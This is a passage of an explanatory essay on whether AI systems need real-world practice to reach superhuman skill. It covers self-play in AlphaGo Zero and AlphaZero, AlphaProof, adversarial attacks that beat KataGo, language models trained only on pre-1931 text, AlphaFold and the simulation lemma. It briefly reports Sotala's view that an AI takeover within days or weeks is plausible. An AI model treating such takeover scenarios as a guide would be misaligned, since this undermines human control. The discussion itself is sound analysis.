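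Another of Sotala's examples shows what a larger simulation might miss. An economist used three variables (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict how Poland would fare during its move from socialism to a market economy. His forecast was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, probably because the government closed unproductive plants less ruthlessly than it had said it would. Sotala observes that the economist could add the government's caution to his next model. Including that variable in a computer model with room for a thousand would also have required a reason, and the economist found his by seeing what happened.

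Sotala argues that the limits on human pattern recognition have little to do with how useful further intelligence would be. The width of the birth canal restricts the size of the brain, and neurons send signals slowly, so it would be a coincidence if the benefits of learning faster ran out exactly where human biology does. He also cites a long-running study of exceptionally able children. Within the top 1%, 32% of the highest quarter later earned doctorates, compared with 20% of the lowest quarter. This suggests that the benefits continue to the top of the human range, but it can't show how far beyond it they extend.

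One of Sotala's predictions has held up well. He suggested that theorem provers, which could check whether a step was valid but often not whether it was useful, might become superhuman if they learned an intuition for good steps. AlphaProof works roughly this way, although its medal-level performance at the Olympiad is not yet superhuman.

He accepts that a system can't simulate people perfectly from the start, because its simulation would be only as good as its current understanding of them. He thinks recordings could correct the simulation. Chess players improve by studying a grandmaster's game, guessing the next move and checking it, and a system could do the same with online conversations. This would supply real information without any practice in the world. But a recorded conversation shows how people responded to what someone actually said, so it is a weaker test of an approach nobody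 has tried.

Sotala concludes that the need for interaction would not necessarily slow an AI system's learning very much, though he expects fields such as physics to require new experiments. He finds no way to establish a minimum time for reaching superhuman ability and therefore considers an AI takeover within days or weeks plausible. The lack of a known minimum is a reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't make such a fast takeover likely. His case for speed is strongest in mathematics and software, where much of the practice is computation that faster computers can shorten.

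## The case for practising in simulation and generalising from there

Some people accept that advanced skills take practice but think nearly all of it can happen in simulation. They believe that simulated practice can make a system better than any human, and that a system with enough varied practice can transfer its skill to real tasks it has never attempted. DeepMind's game-playing programs showed that simulated practice can produce superhuman skill at a few board games. Most of the disagreement is about whether skill learned in simulation transfers to new, real tasks.

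### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by learning to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and never saw a human game. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described how it learned. The program repeats four steps:

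1. A neural network takes in the position and produces a probability p for each possible move, along with a number v that estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
2. Guided by those numbers, a search tries out possible continuations on a simulated board, 1,600 times for each move. The share of tries that went to each move becomes a new, usually better, set of probabilities, π.
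3. The program picks its move using π and plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The next games use the adjusted network.

The search can improve on the network because it also tries moves that the network rates as less likely. At each point it picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions the move has led to so far, and U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.

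Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. After ten tries of A, its bonus is proportional to 0.6/11, or about 0.05, while the bonus for the untried B is proportional to 0.1. Unless A's results look clearly better, the search tries B next. If B turns out to capture a large group of stones, its Q rises and the search keeps returning to it. B might end up with 1,200 of the 1,600 tries. Training would then push the network's probability for B from 10% towards 75%, giving the next search a better starting guess.

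In symbols, training reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. If the network gives v = 0.2 and the player goes on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and the search's. The third keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

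After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. This is good evidence that practice can take a system further than imitation. AlphaGo Zero also learned ladders, a capturing sequence that human beginners learn early, only much later in its training.

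A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games and reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Elo measures playing strength, and a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master, an earlier version of AlphaGo that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, was rated 4,858. A lead of 327 points implies winning about 87% of games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 out of 100 against Master.

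Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from searching during the game. When it played the move its network rated most likely, without searching, its rating was 3,055, slightly below the first AlphaGo's. AlphaGo Zero therefore needs the exact rules of Go when it chooses a move as well as when it trains. An AI system running a company would have no exact rules for the market, so it would have to rely on its trained judgement or search through an approximate model.

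### One algorithm, three games

Later in 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, described AlphaZero, a program that applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero played 100 games against a leading program in each of the three.

| Game | Practice games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
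|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times are short because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games at once. Someone who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million, but AlphaZero won because its network was much better at picking out the positions worth examining.

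DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so the results are not evidence that skill learned in one exact simulator transfers to anything else.

In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's Silver and Hassabis (2017) suggested that similar techniques might work on structured problems beyond games, such as protein folding, saving energy and finding new materials. DeepMind later had great success with protein folding, but AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had measured in laboratories. Nobody had an exact simulator of folding that was practical to run, so it had none to practise in.

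### From games to proofs

AlphaProof extended the method to mathematics, which is much broader than any one game. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as inspired by AlphaZero. It combines AlphaZero's learning algorithm with a language model that proposes steps in a proof. A proof checker called Lean serves the same role as the rules of Go. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs for every human proof it started from.

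Self-play gives a Go program all the exercises it needs, but a theorem prover needs someone to supply statements for it to prove. DeepMind created 80 million of them for its prover, AlphaProof, by using software to translate mathematics from ordinary language into Lean, Nature Asia reports. Translation errors should do little damage, because AlphaProof can still try to prove a mistranslated statement and Lean will still reject a faulty proof. By contrast, if the customers in a simulated company behave unrealistically, the simulation could reward the wrong decision.

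At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems, which is silver-medal standard according to Google DeepMind (2024). The problems were new, so AlphaProof had learned skills that generalise across formal mathematics. People first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand. That takes little work for a precisely worded algebra problem, but when the task is to turn around a struggling company, working out what the problem is could be most of the job.

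### Training on each task or generalising to new ones

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Richard Ngo, who has worked as a researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguished two ways of building capable systems. Developers can optimise a system for each task separately, or they can train a system to generalise from earlier experience to new tasks. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, a summary of Ngo's work, gives the example of a task-specific system that becomes good at chess by playing only chess, and a general one that trains on many other games and puzzles, then picks up chess when it needs to.

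AlphaZero is task-specific in this sense, and Ngo argues that the same approach couldn't produce a chief executive. The results of a big decision can take years to appear, and there are few examples to learn from. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games were instead a five-year term running a company, training would take 220 million years. Even with 10,000 companies run at once, it would take 22,000 years. A system would have to learn skills elsewhere first and then need only a little experience of the job.

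Ngo gave a more general reason in a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He argued that a system in a narrow domain can memorise many rules of thumb, but these aren't enough when a task takes a long time, varies widely or offers little data. The system then has to get more out of less information.

Filan asked whether neural networks could do this, since they seemed to him to rely on shallow patterns. He mentioned that some people intuitively expect a network to need far fewer examples to understand a new field if it can reason through possible futures internally, much as AlphaZero's search does. Ngo agreed that general AI would need real reasoning, but he thought reasoning was closely related to the pattern recognition that networks already do, so it might not need a new kind of network.

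Ngo's argument is a strong case against training an AI chief executive by trial and error in the real world. It is a weaker case for simulation, because the AI could get its earlier experience from smaller real tasks instead. People usually become chief executives after years in other real jobs, where they have hired people, lost customers and negotiated contracts.

The argument also depends on there being no good simulator of a company. With one, a system might complete millions of simulated terms in a few days, and the task-specific approach could then work.

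### Physics as a game with more moves

Isaac King, a reader of Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, has argued that good simulators are possible for much more than games. King says the real world, like chess, follows fairly simple, deterministic rules, the laws of physics, but has many more possible moves. On this view, developers could simulate the physical world and train a neural network on the results, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero.

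Quantum physics is not usually considered deterministic, but this doesn't weaken King's argument much. Programs have learned superhuman backgammon through self-play, even though the game uses dice. A rule that gives the probability of each result can be enough for practice.

A more serious problem is that a player needs to know the position as well as the rules. AlphaZero has the full state of the board before every move, but nobody knows the state of every part in a factory, let alone what its customers are thinking. King treats the rules as the hard part, as Ruthenis does in the argument about understanding.

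Exact physical simulation also takes far too much computation, as the earlier example of 300 interacting particles showed. Any practical simulator would be approximate, so we can infer much less from AlphaZero's success about whether the skills will carry over to real tasks.

King could reply that an approximate simulator may be good enough. Lee agrees about some simple mechanical tasks, but he expects the difficulty of simulation to rise steeply as tasks become more complicated. He thinks driving already shows how hard it is to simulate other people.

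### Automating AI research first

Developers may not need a simulator of the whole world if they can first automate AI research. Most of this research takes place on computers, and much of it can be checked by running tests on code or comparing the test scores of models trained with different methods. A system could practise this work until it was better than the best human researchers, and copies of it could then design systems that were much better at learning everything else.

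Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He writes that developers only need to automate AI research. Robotics and laboratory biology may be hard to automate, but AI research doesn't need robots or laboratories. He thinks a huge number of automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress within a year, and that the resulting systems could then solve robotics, which he sees as mainly a problem of algorithms.

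*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar argument into a detailed scenario in which a fictional company concentrates on building AI systems that speed up its own research. The company first develops a superhuman programmer, then a superhuman AI researcher, and eventually a system that outperforms the best humans at every cognitive task.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects these geniuses to face more obstacles when they work on the outside world, because experiments on living things take time and some of the necessary data don't exist yet. He forecasts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years, but that this would still involve a great deal of laboratory work.

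A thought experiment from Ngo shows the appeal and the weakness of this route. He asked Filan to imagine 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists thinking a thousand times faster than normal. They could do 500 years of thinking in six months, but he acknowledged that they would find it much harder to engage with the external world.

How much this matters depends on how much of their work is waiting for experiments. If a tenth of those 500 years went on experiments that nobody could speed up, the thinking would take about five months but the experiments would still take 50 years, so the work as a whole would go only about ten times faster. The speedup could be larger, because better scientists might need fewer experiments. AI research has an advantage because its experiments run on computers, though large ones still take weeks and a lot of expensive hardware.

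The argument is therefore most convincing for AI research itself. Extending it to everything else depends on whether researchers in a data centre could recognise a learning method that works well on real jobs. Reed and Forethought disagree on this question.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Superhuman Go programs have a serious weakness that human amateurs don't share, even though practice in simulation should work best in Go, because a program trained on a digital board faces no sim-to-real gap.

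In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned through self-play, much as AlphaZero did. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could therefore learn strategies that beat this opponent, even if they would lose to any other.

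The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the attack against the corrected program and found a weakness that was harder to fix. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

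KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it examines 4,096 positions before each move, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. More search helped KataGo only a little. At ten million positions a move, which would take over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary could beat KataGo but played normal Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, whom KataGo could beat. A single ranking of playing strength, such as Elo, can't represent this cycle.

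Humans could copy the attack. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others used the same idea to beat several other leading Go programs.

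KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions containing these rings. The original adversary then won almost no games. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again after KataGo had done more than twice as much of the extra training. A new adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary exploited a different weakness, getting the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no good reason, and won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

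KataGo also went through a nine-round arms race. In each round it trained against an adversary, and then a new adversary learned to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could reliably beat the adversaries it had trained against. But the last adversary, which it hadn't trained against, won 42% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defence, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

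For their last defence, the researchers trained a new Go program from scratch using a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's type of neural network. The program won two of its three games against human professionals, but it still lost 78% of games to a ring-making adversary.

The last result makes the type of network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that is a copy of the program has the same weaknesses and rarely exploits them. They haven't ruled out a more general problem with neural networks.

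These Go programs practised under the correct rules, so simulator errors did not cause their failure. An exact simulator of Go can produce every legal position, but a program practises only on the positions its games reach. A system trained in a perfect simulator of a market could also have weaknesses that no simulated competitor had exposed. These would be especially dangerous in finance or war, where other people benefit from finding them. A mistake that occurs in one of a thousand random situations may do little harm until an opponent can create that situation every time.

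The attacks on KataGo don't show that practice in the world would have worked better. Many enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses. Another program found them by practising on a computer. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of opponents, or letting a Go program keep learning while an opponent looks for its weaknesses, and both could be done in simulation.

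The failed defences cast more doubt on the claim that simulated practice generalises. A person who understands the trick can recognise a ring of a different size or with different stones inside it, and the researchers found that these variations barely changed how hard the attack was for humans to defend against. The programs had trained on many examples and still failed on new variations, even though the board and rules were the same. But they had learned only Go, so a system with much broader training might generalise better.

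## What existing data cannot tell an AI about the world

An AI system looking for a new drug or a new theory of gravity has only what people have measured and recorded so far, whereas a Go program starts with all the rules of its game. Some people think existing data already determine the answers to many advanced problems, so a good enough reasoner could work them out. Others think someone would have to make new measurements first.

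Probability theory makes the disagreement more precise. Let D be all the existing data, and let A and B be two theories that might explain it. Then

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

P(A)/P(B) is how plausible theory A is compared with theory B before anyone looks at the data, D. A might be more plausible because it is simpler, for example. If both theories make D equally likely, P(D | A)/P(D | B) is 1 and the data give no reason to prefer either. A better reasoner might think of a third theory, or calculate the predictions of A and B more exactly and find that they differ about something already in D. But if A and B agree about everything anyone has measured, reasoning can only help to judge which was more plausible before the data. To get evidence that favors one of them, someone has to measure something on which they disagree.

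### Nineteenth-century physics with a superhuman mathematician

Juggins, who argues that AI systems must learn advanced skills by practice, imagines giving late nineteenth-century scientists an AI system with superhuman mathematical ability and asks how much modern physics they could have worked out without new experiments. The answer varies a lot from one discovery to another.

They would have done well with the light from hydrogen. Hot hydrogen glows at a few sharp wavelengths, and physicists had measured four visible ones accurately. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula that fits all four, with λ in nanometres:

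λ = 364.56 × n² / (n² − 4)

Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible spectral lines gives 656.2, 486.1, 434.0 and 410.1 nanometres when n is 3, 4, 5 and 6, each within a tenth of a nanometre of the measured value. Balmer worked from other people's measurements, and a superhuman mathematician could presumably have found his formula in moments.

Explaining the formula was much harder. Niels Bohr's 1913 explanation had an electron circling a tiny nucleus. Physicists in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory had discovered the nucleus by firing alpha particles at metal foil and seeing a few bounce back. Those particles came from radioactive material, and nobody knew about radioactivity until Henri Becquerel noticed in 1896 that uranium darkened photographic plates. A reasoner in 1890 might have guessed that atoms have nuclei, but it would have had little reason to prefer that guess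 over others.

The radiation from hot objects is a closer case. In 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed a formula for how much energy a perfectly black object radiates at each wavelength, and it fitted the measurements then available. Max Planck's formula of 1900, which led to quantum mechanics, gives Wien's value multiplied by

1 / (1 − e⁻ˣ), where x = 14,388 / (λT)

with λ in micrometres and the temperature T in kelvin. At 1,500 kelvin and 2 micrometres, the two formulas differ by less than 1%. At 51 micrometres, Planck's value is nearly six times Wien's. Experimenters in Berlin measured radiation at such long wavelengths in 1900, and Planck presented his formula within weeks of hearing their results.

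A superhuman mathematician might have found Planck's formula for the radiation from a hot object without the Berlin measurements. Classical physics implied that the energy at long wavelengths should rise in proportion to temperature, and Planck's formula is a simple one that fits this and also matches Wien's formula at short wavelengths. But classical physics also implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy at short wavelengths, which is absurd. The mathematician would have had to trust classical physics at long wavelengths, where nobody had checked it, and reject it at short wavelengths, where it failed. Planck's formula would have been a good candidate, but the Berlin measurements would still have been the reason to believe it.

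General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is probably the best example of what reasoning can do with old data. Nobody had measured the bending of starlight when Einstein finished the theory in 1915, though Big Think describes the theory as a response to a crisis in which both starlight and the motion of planets disagreed with Newton. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that Einstein faced no crisis in the data. According to The Decoder's summary of his argument, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, the one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an unseen planet. Zahavy thinks a system trained to reduce prediction errors would also have blamed an unseen planet. He accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but doubts that it could have invented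 them.

Zahavy's argument is about the limits of language models, but his account of how Einstein developed general relativity supports the view that existing data can be enough. Einstein evidently used very little data, and he started from a fact people had known for centuries, that all objects fall at the same rate.

Physicists needed further evidence before they accepted general relativity. In 1913 Gunnar Nordström had published a rival theory in which objects also fall at the same rate but gravity doesn't bend light. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) describes how general relativity explained the extra 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession without being adjusted to fit, then predicted that starlight passing the Sun would bend by twice the Newtonian amount. Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues tested this prediction during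 an eclipse in 1919. Mercury's orbit already counted against Nordström's theory, but unseen matter near the Sun could have accounted for that discrepancy, and the eclipse result was harder to explain in such a way.

### Language models that stop at a date

Silver and Sutton suggest that a system trained on human thought from 1,000 years ago might have explained the world by appealing to God, one trained on thought from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics, and one trained on thought from 50 years ago by quantum mechanics. This is a good argument against imitation, but old records also contain measurements, which can lead to new theories. Johannes Kepler used observations that Tycho Brahe had left at his death to work out that Mars moves in an ellipse.

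Researchers can now test something like this by training language models only on old text. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), he expects an AI system to pass within a decade. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) had already argued that the ability to produce insights like relativity should count as an important feature of superintelligence, and proposed a practical test for it.

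The most fully described model of this kind is talkie, which has 13 billion adjustable numbers and is small by current standards. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases.

One test measured how improbable talkie rated nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The measure, called surprise, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigns to a text. Dividing it by the text's length in bytes gives bits per byte. An increase of 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-character description about a thousand times less likely. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The test measures only how unlikely talkie rates descriptions of later events,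 so it doesn't show whether talkie could make a discovery.

Another test was closer to invention. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example Python programs and 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved some problems, and larger models did better, but every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, a model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It had apparently understood that decoding reverses encoding. That is impressive for a model with no knowledge of computers, but it is much easier than inventing the computer.

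Levine and colleagues suggest testing such models on later inventions, including the helicopter, Alan Turing's theoretical computer and the photocopier, but they report no results. Such tests would also have to deal with leakage, where later information gets into the training data. Old books often have modern introductions or footnotes, and some documents carry the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. If those facts got through the filter, a footnote about relativity could too. Levine and colleagues also used present-day Claude models to judge and improve talkie's conversation, which is another source of modern influence on its behaviour.

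GPT-1900 is a more direct attempt at physics. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the developer trained it on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, then on physics texts, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. These include radiation from hot objects, radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on the physics test, and a later one did better. The score is hard to interpret as evidence of discovery because the developer chose the observations and presented them as contradictions. Much of what Planck and Einstein achieved was working out which oddities deserved a new theory.

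Two other projects show why clean tests are difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM and uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to check it for leaks, not to test whether it can make discoveries. Even a correct answer about an event before 1913 could have come from a modern account of it. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) removed astronomy from a small model's general training text and then trained the model on astronomy from before Copernicus. Few such texts were available to use in public English translations. An earlier cut-off date leaves more discoveries to test a model on but less text to train it on.

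Telling a powerful modern model to ignore everything after 1911 may not work, though it would be much easier. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that such instructions work well when a question asks directly about the forbidden knowledge, but much less well when the knowledge is only causally related to the question. A modern model told to answer a question about gravity as if it were 1911 might avoid mentioning Einstein and still reason its way straight to his equations.

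None of these tests shows a model making a major discovery from earlier text. But the models are weak, so this is little evidence that a future system couldn't do it. Even a success would need careful interpretation, because we already know that someone could reach the theory Hassabis chose mainly by thinking. A test with a cut-off of 1895 and radioactivity as the target would be much harder, and quite possibly unfair.

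### What AlphaFold found in old measurements

AlphaFold is the best modern evidence that existing data can contain answers nobody has extracted. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had spent decades trying to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes to within about the width of an atom, in a competition whose organisers checked the predictions against structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published.

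DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 measured protein structures and large databases of protein sequences. The sequences can help show which amino acids touch when a protein folds. Suppose two that are far apart on the chain touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may work only if another mutation makes the other smaller. Related species will then tend to have both changes or neither, so a program can infer the contact by comparing their sequences. This information was already in public databases, and AlphaFold used it far better than people had.

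AlphaFold's successes give some support to Ruthenis's suspicion that existing data are nearly enough to design nanotechnology, and are a reason to be careful about saying that data on a subject have run out. But AlphaFold's training set contained a huge number of measured answers to the same kind of question. Its successes are therefore better evidence about designing new proteins, the kind of molecular machine found in nature, than about designing machines from materials nobody has studied at that scale.

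AlphaFold 2's failures fit this explanation. It is much less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, because it has fewer sequences to compare. It usually predicts one shape for a protein that switches between several, and some proteins have no fixed shape. It is also poor at predicting whether a single mutation will stop a protein from folding. Biologists routinely use its predictions, but they still measure structures when the details matter.

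Historical archives can hold answers in the same way. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes how the historian Mark Humphries used an OpenAI model to identify the likely author of an unsigned 1808 sketchbook. The model suggested a French aristocrat and found a reference to his travel journal in a 2014 doctoral thesis. Humphries then confirmed the match from the handwriting and the descriptions of the journey. All the evidence already existed, but it was hard to find and put together.

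### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Sometimes no possible data would be precise enough to give the answer. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) gives the example of a pinball table with three round disks in a triangle at the top, where the aim is to keep the ball bouncing between them. Heninger leaves out friction, slope and anything else that would make prediction harder.

Suppose the ball hits a disk of radius R slightly to one side of where we expected, by a distance δ. The disk is curved, so the ball meets its surface at an angle that differs by at least δ/R. Bouncing doubles the difference to 2δ/R. By the time the ball has travelled a distance L to the next disk, it is off course by at least

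(2L / R) × δ

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. After N bounces the error is at least 5ᴺ times the original.

Suppose we know the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. The error grows to 0.04 millimetres after eight bounces and 2.4 centimetres after twelve. By then it is larger than the radius of a disk, so we can no longer say whether the ball will hit the next one. Measuring the position more precisely wouldn't help, because quantum mechanics would then make the ball's velocity less certain.

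An error in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error of a tenth of a millimetre would pass 6 centimetres after four bounces. A superintelligent system could predict more bounces than we can, but each thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about four, since 5⁴ is 625. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball beyond the twelfth bounce, however good its simulator.

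This is a limit on prediction, but people can often control what they can't predict. Heninger points out that professional pinball players rarely let the ball go where its motion is chaotic. They catch it on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores points and catch it again. If a player could also correct the ball's course after every bounce, each error would grow only fivefold before the next correction. The limit matters most for plans that can't be adjusted along the way. An AI system that expected to succeed on its first try would have to find a plan that avoided chaotic steps or left room for corrections.

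Besides chaos, a player on a real pinball table has to deal with worn bumpers and an uneven surface. One of Ruthenis's critics argued that even an unlimited intelligence couldn't learn about these from a photograph, so it couldn't play an unfamiliar table expertly. The critic added that learning about them wouldn't take thousands of games. A camera could film the ball rolling across the table from several directions and at several speeds. On a table 50 centimetres wide, fifty rolls a centimetre apart would cover the surface once, so a few hundred rolls might be enough for a good map. Ruthenis was happy with this, since the AI would be measuring the table instead of practising on it.

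They still disagreed about what the example implies. Ruthenis replied that the laws of physics are much simpler than the details of a pinball table, and that almost everything we observe is evidence about those laws. This seems right, but it suggests that existing data are much better evidence for general laws than for particular facts, such as which machine in a factory jams on humid days.

### AI systems that run experiments

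Physicists now have something close to the assistant that juggins imagined. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 physics answers that tests had marked wrong and found real physics errors in only 12. The best models' scores rose to as high as 94% after the researchers dealt with flawed questions, though these scores cover only the questions they kept. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes an OpenAI model that solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems and exposed small mistakes in some of the experts' solutions. All of these problems were well defined, so they tested calculation more than discovery.

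Quantum gravity, the attempt to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, shows the limits of an AI assistant. IO+ reports that in November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal developed with a lot of help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The proposal reproduces a known formula for black holes and gives Einstein's equations at low energies. Reactions were mixed, and one physicist pointed to problems the AI had introduced.

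Even a flawless theory of quantum gravity would face the difficulty that Science 2.0 describes. Physicists already have several mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity and no experimental result that favours one of them. Any serious candidate has to reproduce Einstein's equations at low energies, so meeting that requirement doesn't set a theory apart. The theories should clearly differ at energies around 10¹⁵ times higher than those in the largest particle collider. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests a way to find out how much of the problem is the lack of data. If AI systems could discover hidden laws in artificial worlds, or rediscover old theories without having seen them, but made no comparable advances in real physics, the cause might be that the remaining theories are too complex or impossible to test.

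An AI system can run some experiments itself. Logan Wright's group at Yale has built an experiment in which a computer controls every input and records every output, and has let Claude operate it. According to The News International, Claude varies the shape of laser pulses, fires them at a rubidium atom and collects the results, and can do in one night what would take a person a week. The reported gain is in speed, and the article does not compare Claude with a person or a simpler program using the same equipment.

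In the simplest case, a pulse of light lasting a time t moves an atom from one state to another with probability sin²(Ωt/2), where Ω depends on the strength of the light at the atom. A pulse with Ωt = π should always work. If weak light makes Ω 10% lower than intended, it works 97.6% of the time. A pulse eleven times as long should also always work, but with the same error it works only 2.4% of the time. Claude can get the formula from any textbook, but the value of Ω in one laboratory on one night depends on the alignment of the laser and the state of the equipment, so someone or something has to measure it.

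Wright's experiment suits an AI system unusually well because the atom responds almost at once and the system can immediately try again. Trials of Alzheimer's drugs, by contrast, commonly last about eighteen months because it takes that long to see whether patients are declining more slowly.

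## How errors in a simulator carry over to real performance

If each real result takes eighteen months, a developer has a strong reason to let a system practise in a simulator instead. Any simulator of a drug trial or a factory will be slightly wrong, so the developer needs to know how much a small error in the simulator can reduce the system's real performance.

### The simulation lemma

The standard answer is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). If a simulator gives nearly the right probabilities for what happens next, and nearly the right rewards, then any policy earns nearly the same total reward in the simulator as in the world. They used the lemma to work out how often a learning algorithm has to try each action before it can rely on its own model of an unfamiliar environment.

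Researchers now usually write the lemma in a later form, which needs a few symbols:

- P(s′ | s, a) is, as before, the world's probability of each next situation, and P̂(s′ | s, a) is the simulator's.
- e is the largest error the simulator makes in any single step, measured as ½ Σ |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)|. This measure is the total variation. If a braking car really stops in time with probability 90%, and the simulator gives 90.1%, the error for that step is 0.001.
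- r is the simulator's largest error about a reward, where every reward lies between 0 and 1.
- g is the discount factor (here it has nothing to do with gravity). A reward t steps away counts gᵗ times as much as an immediate one, so the most any policy can earn is 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g).
- V is the total discounted reward a policy can expect in the world, and V̂ is what it can expect in the simulator.

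The lemma is then

|V̂ − V| ≤ r/(1 − g) + g·e/(1 − g)²

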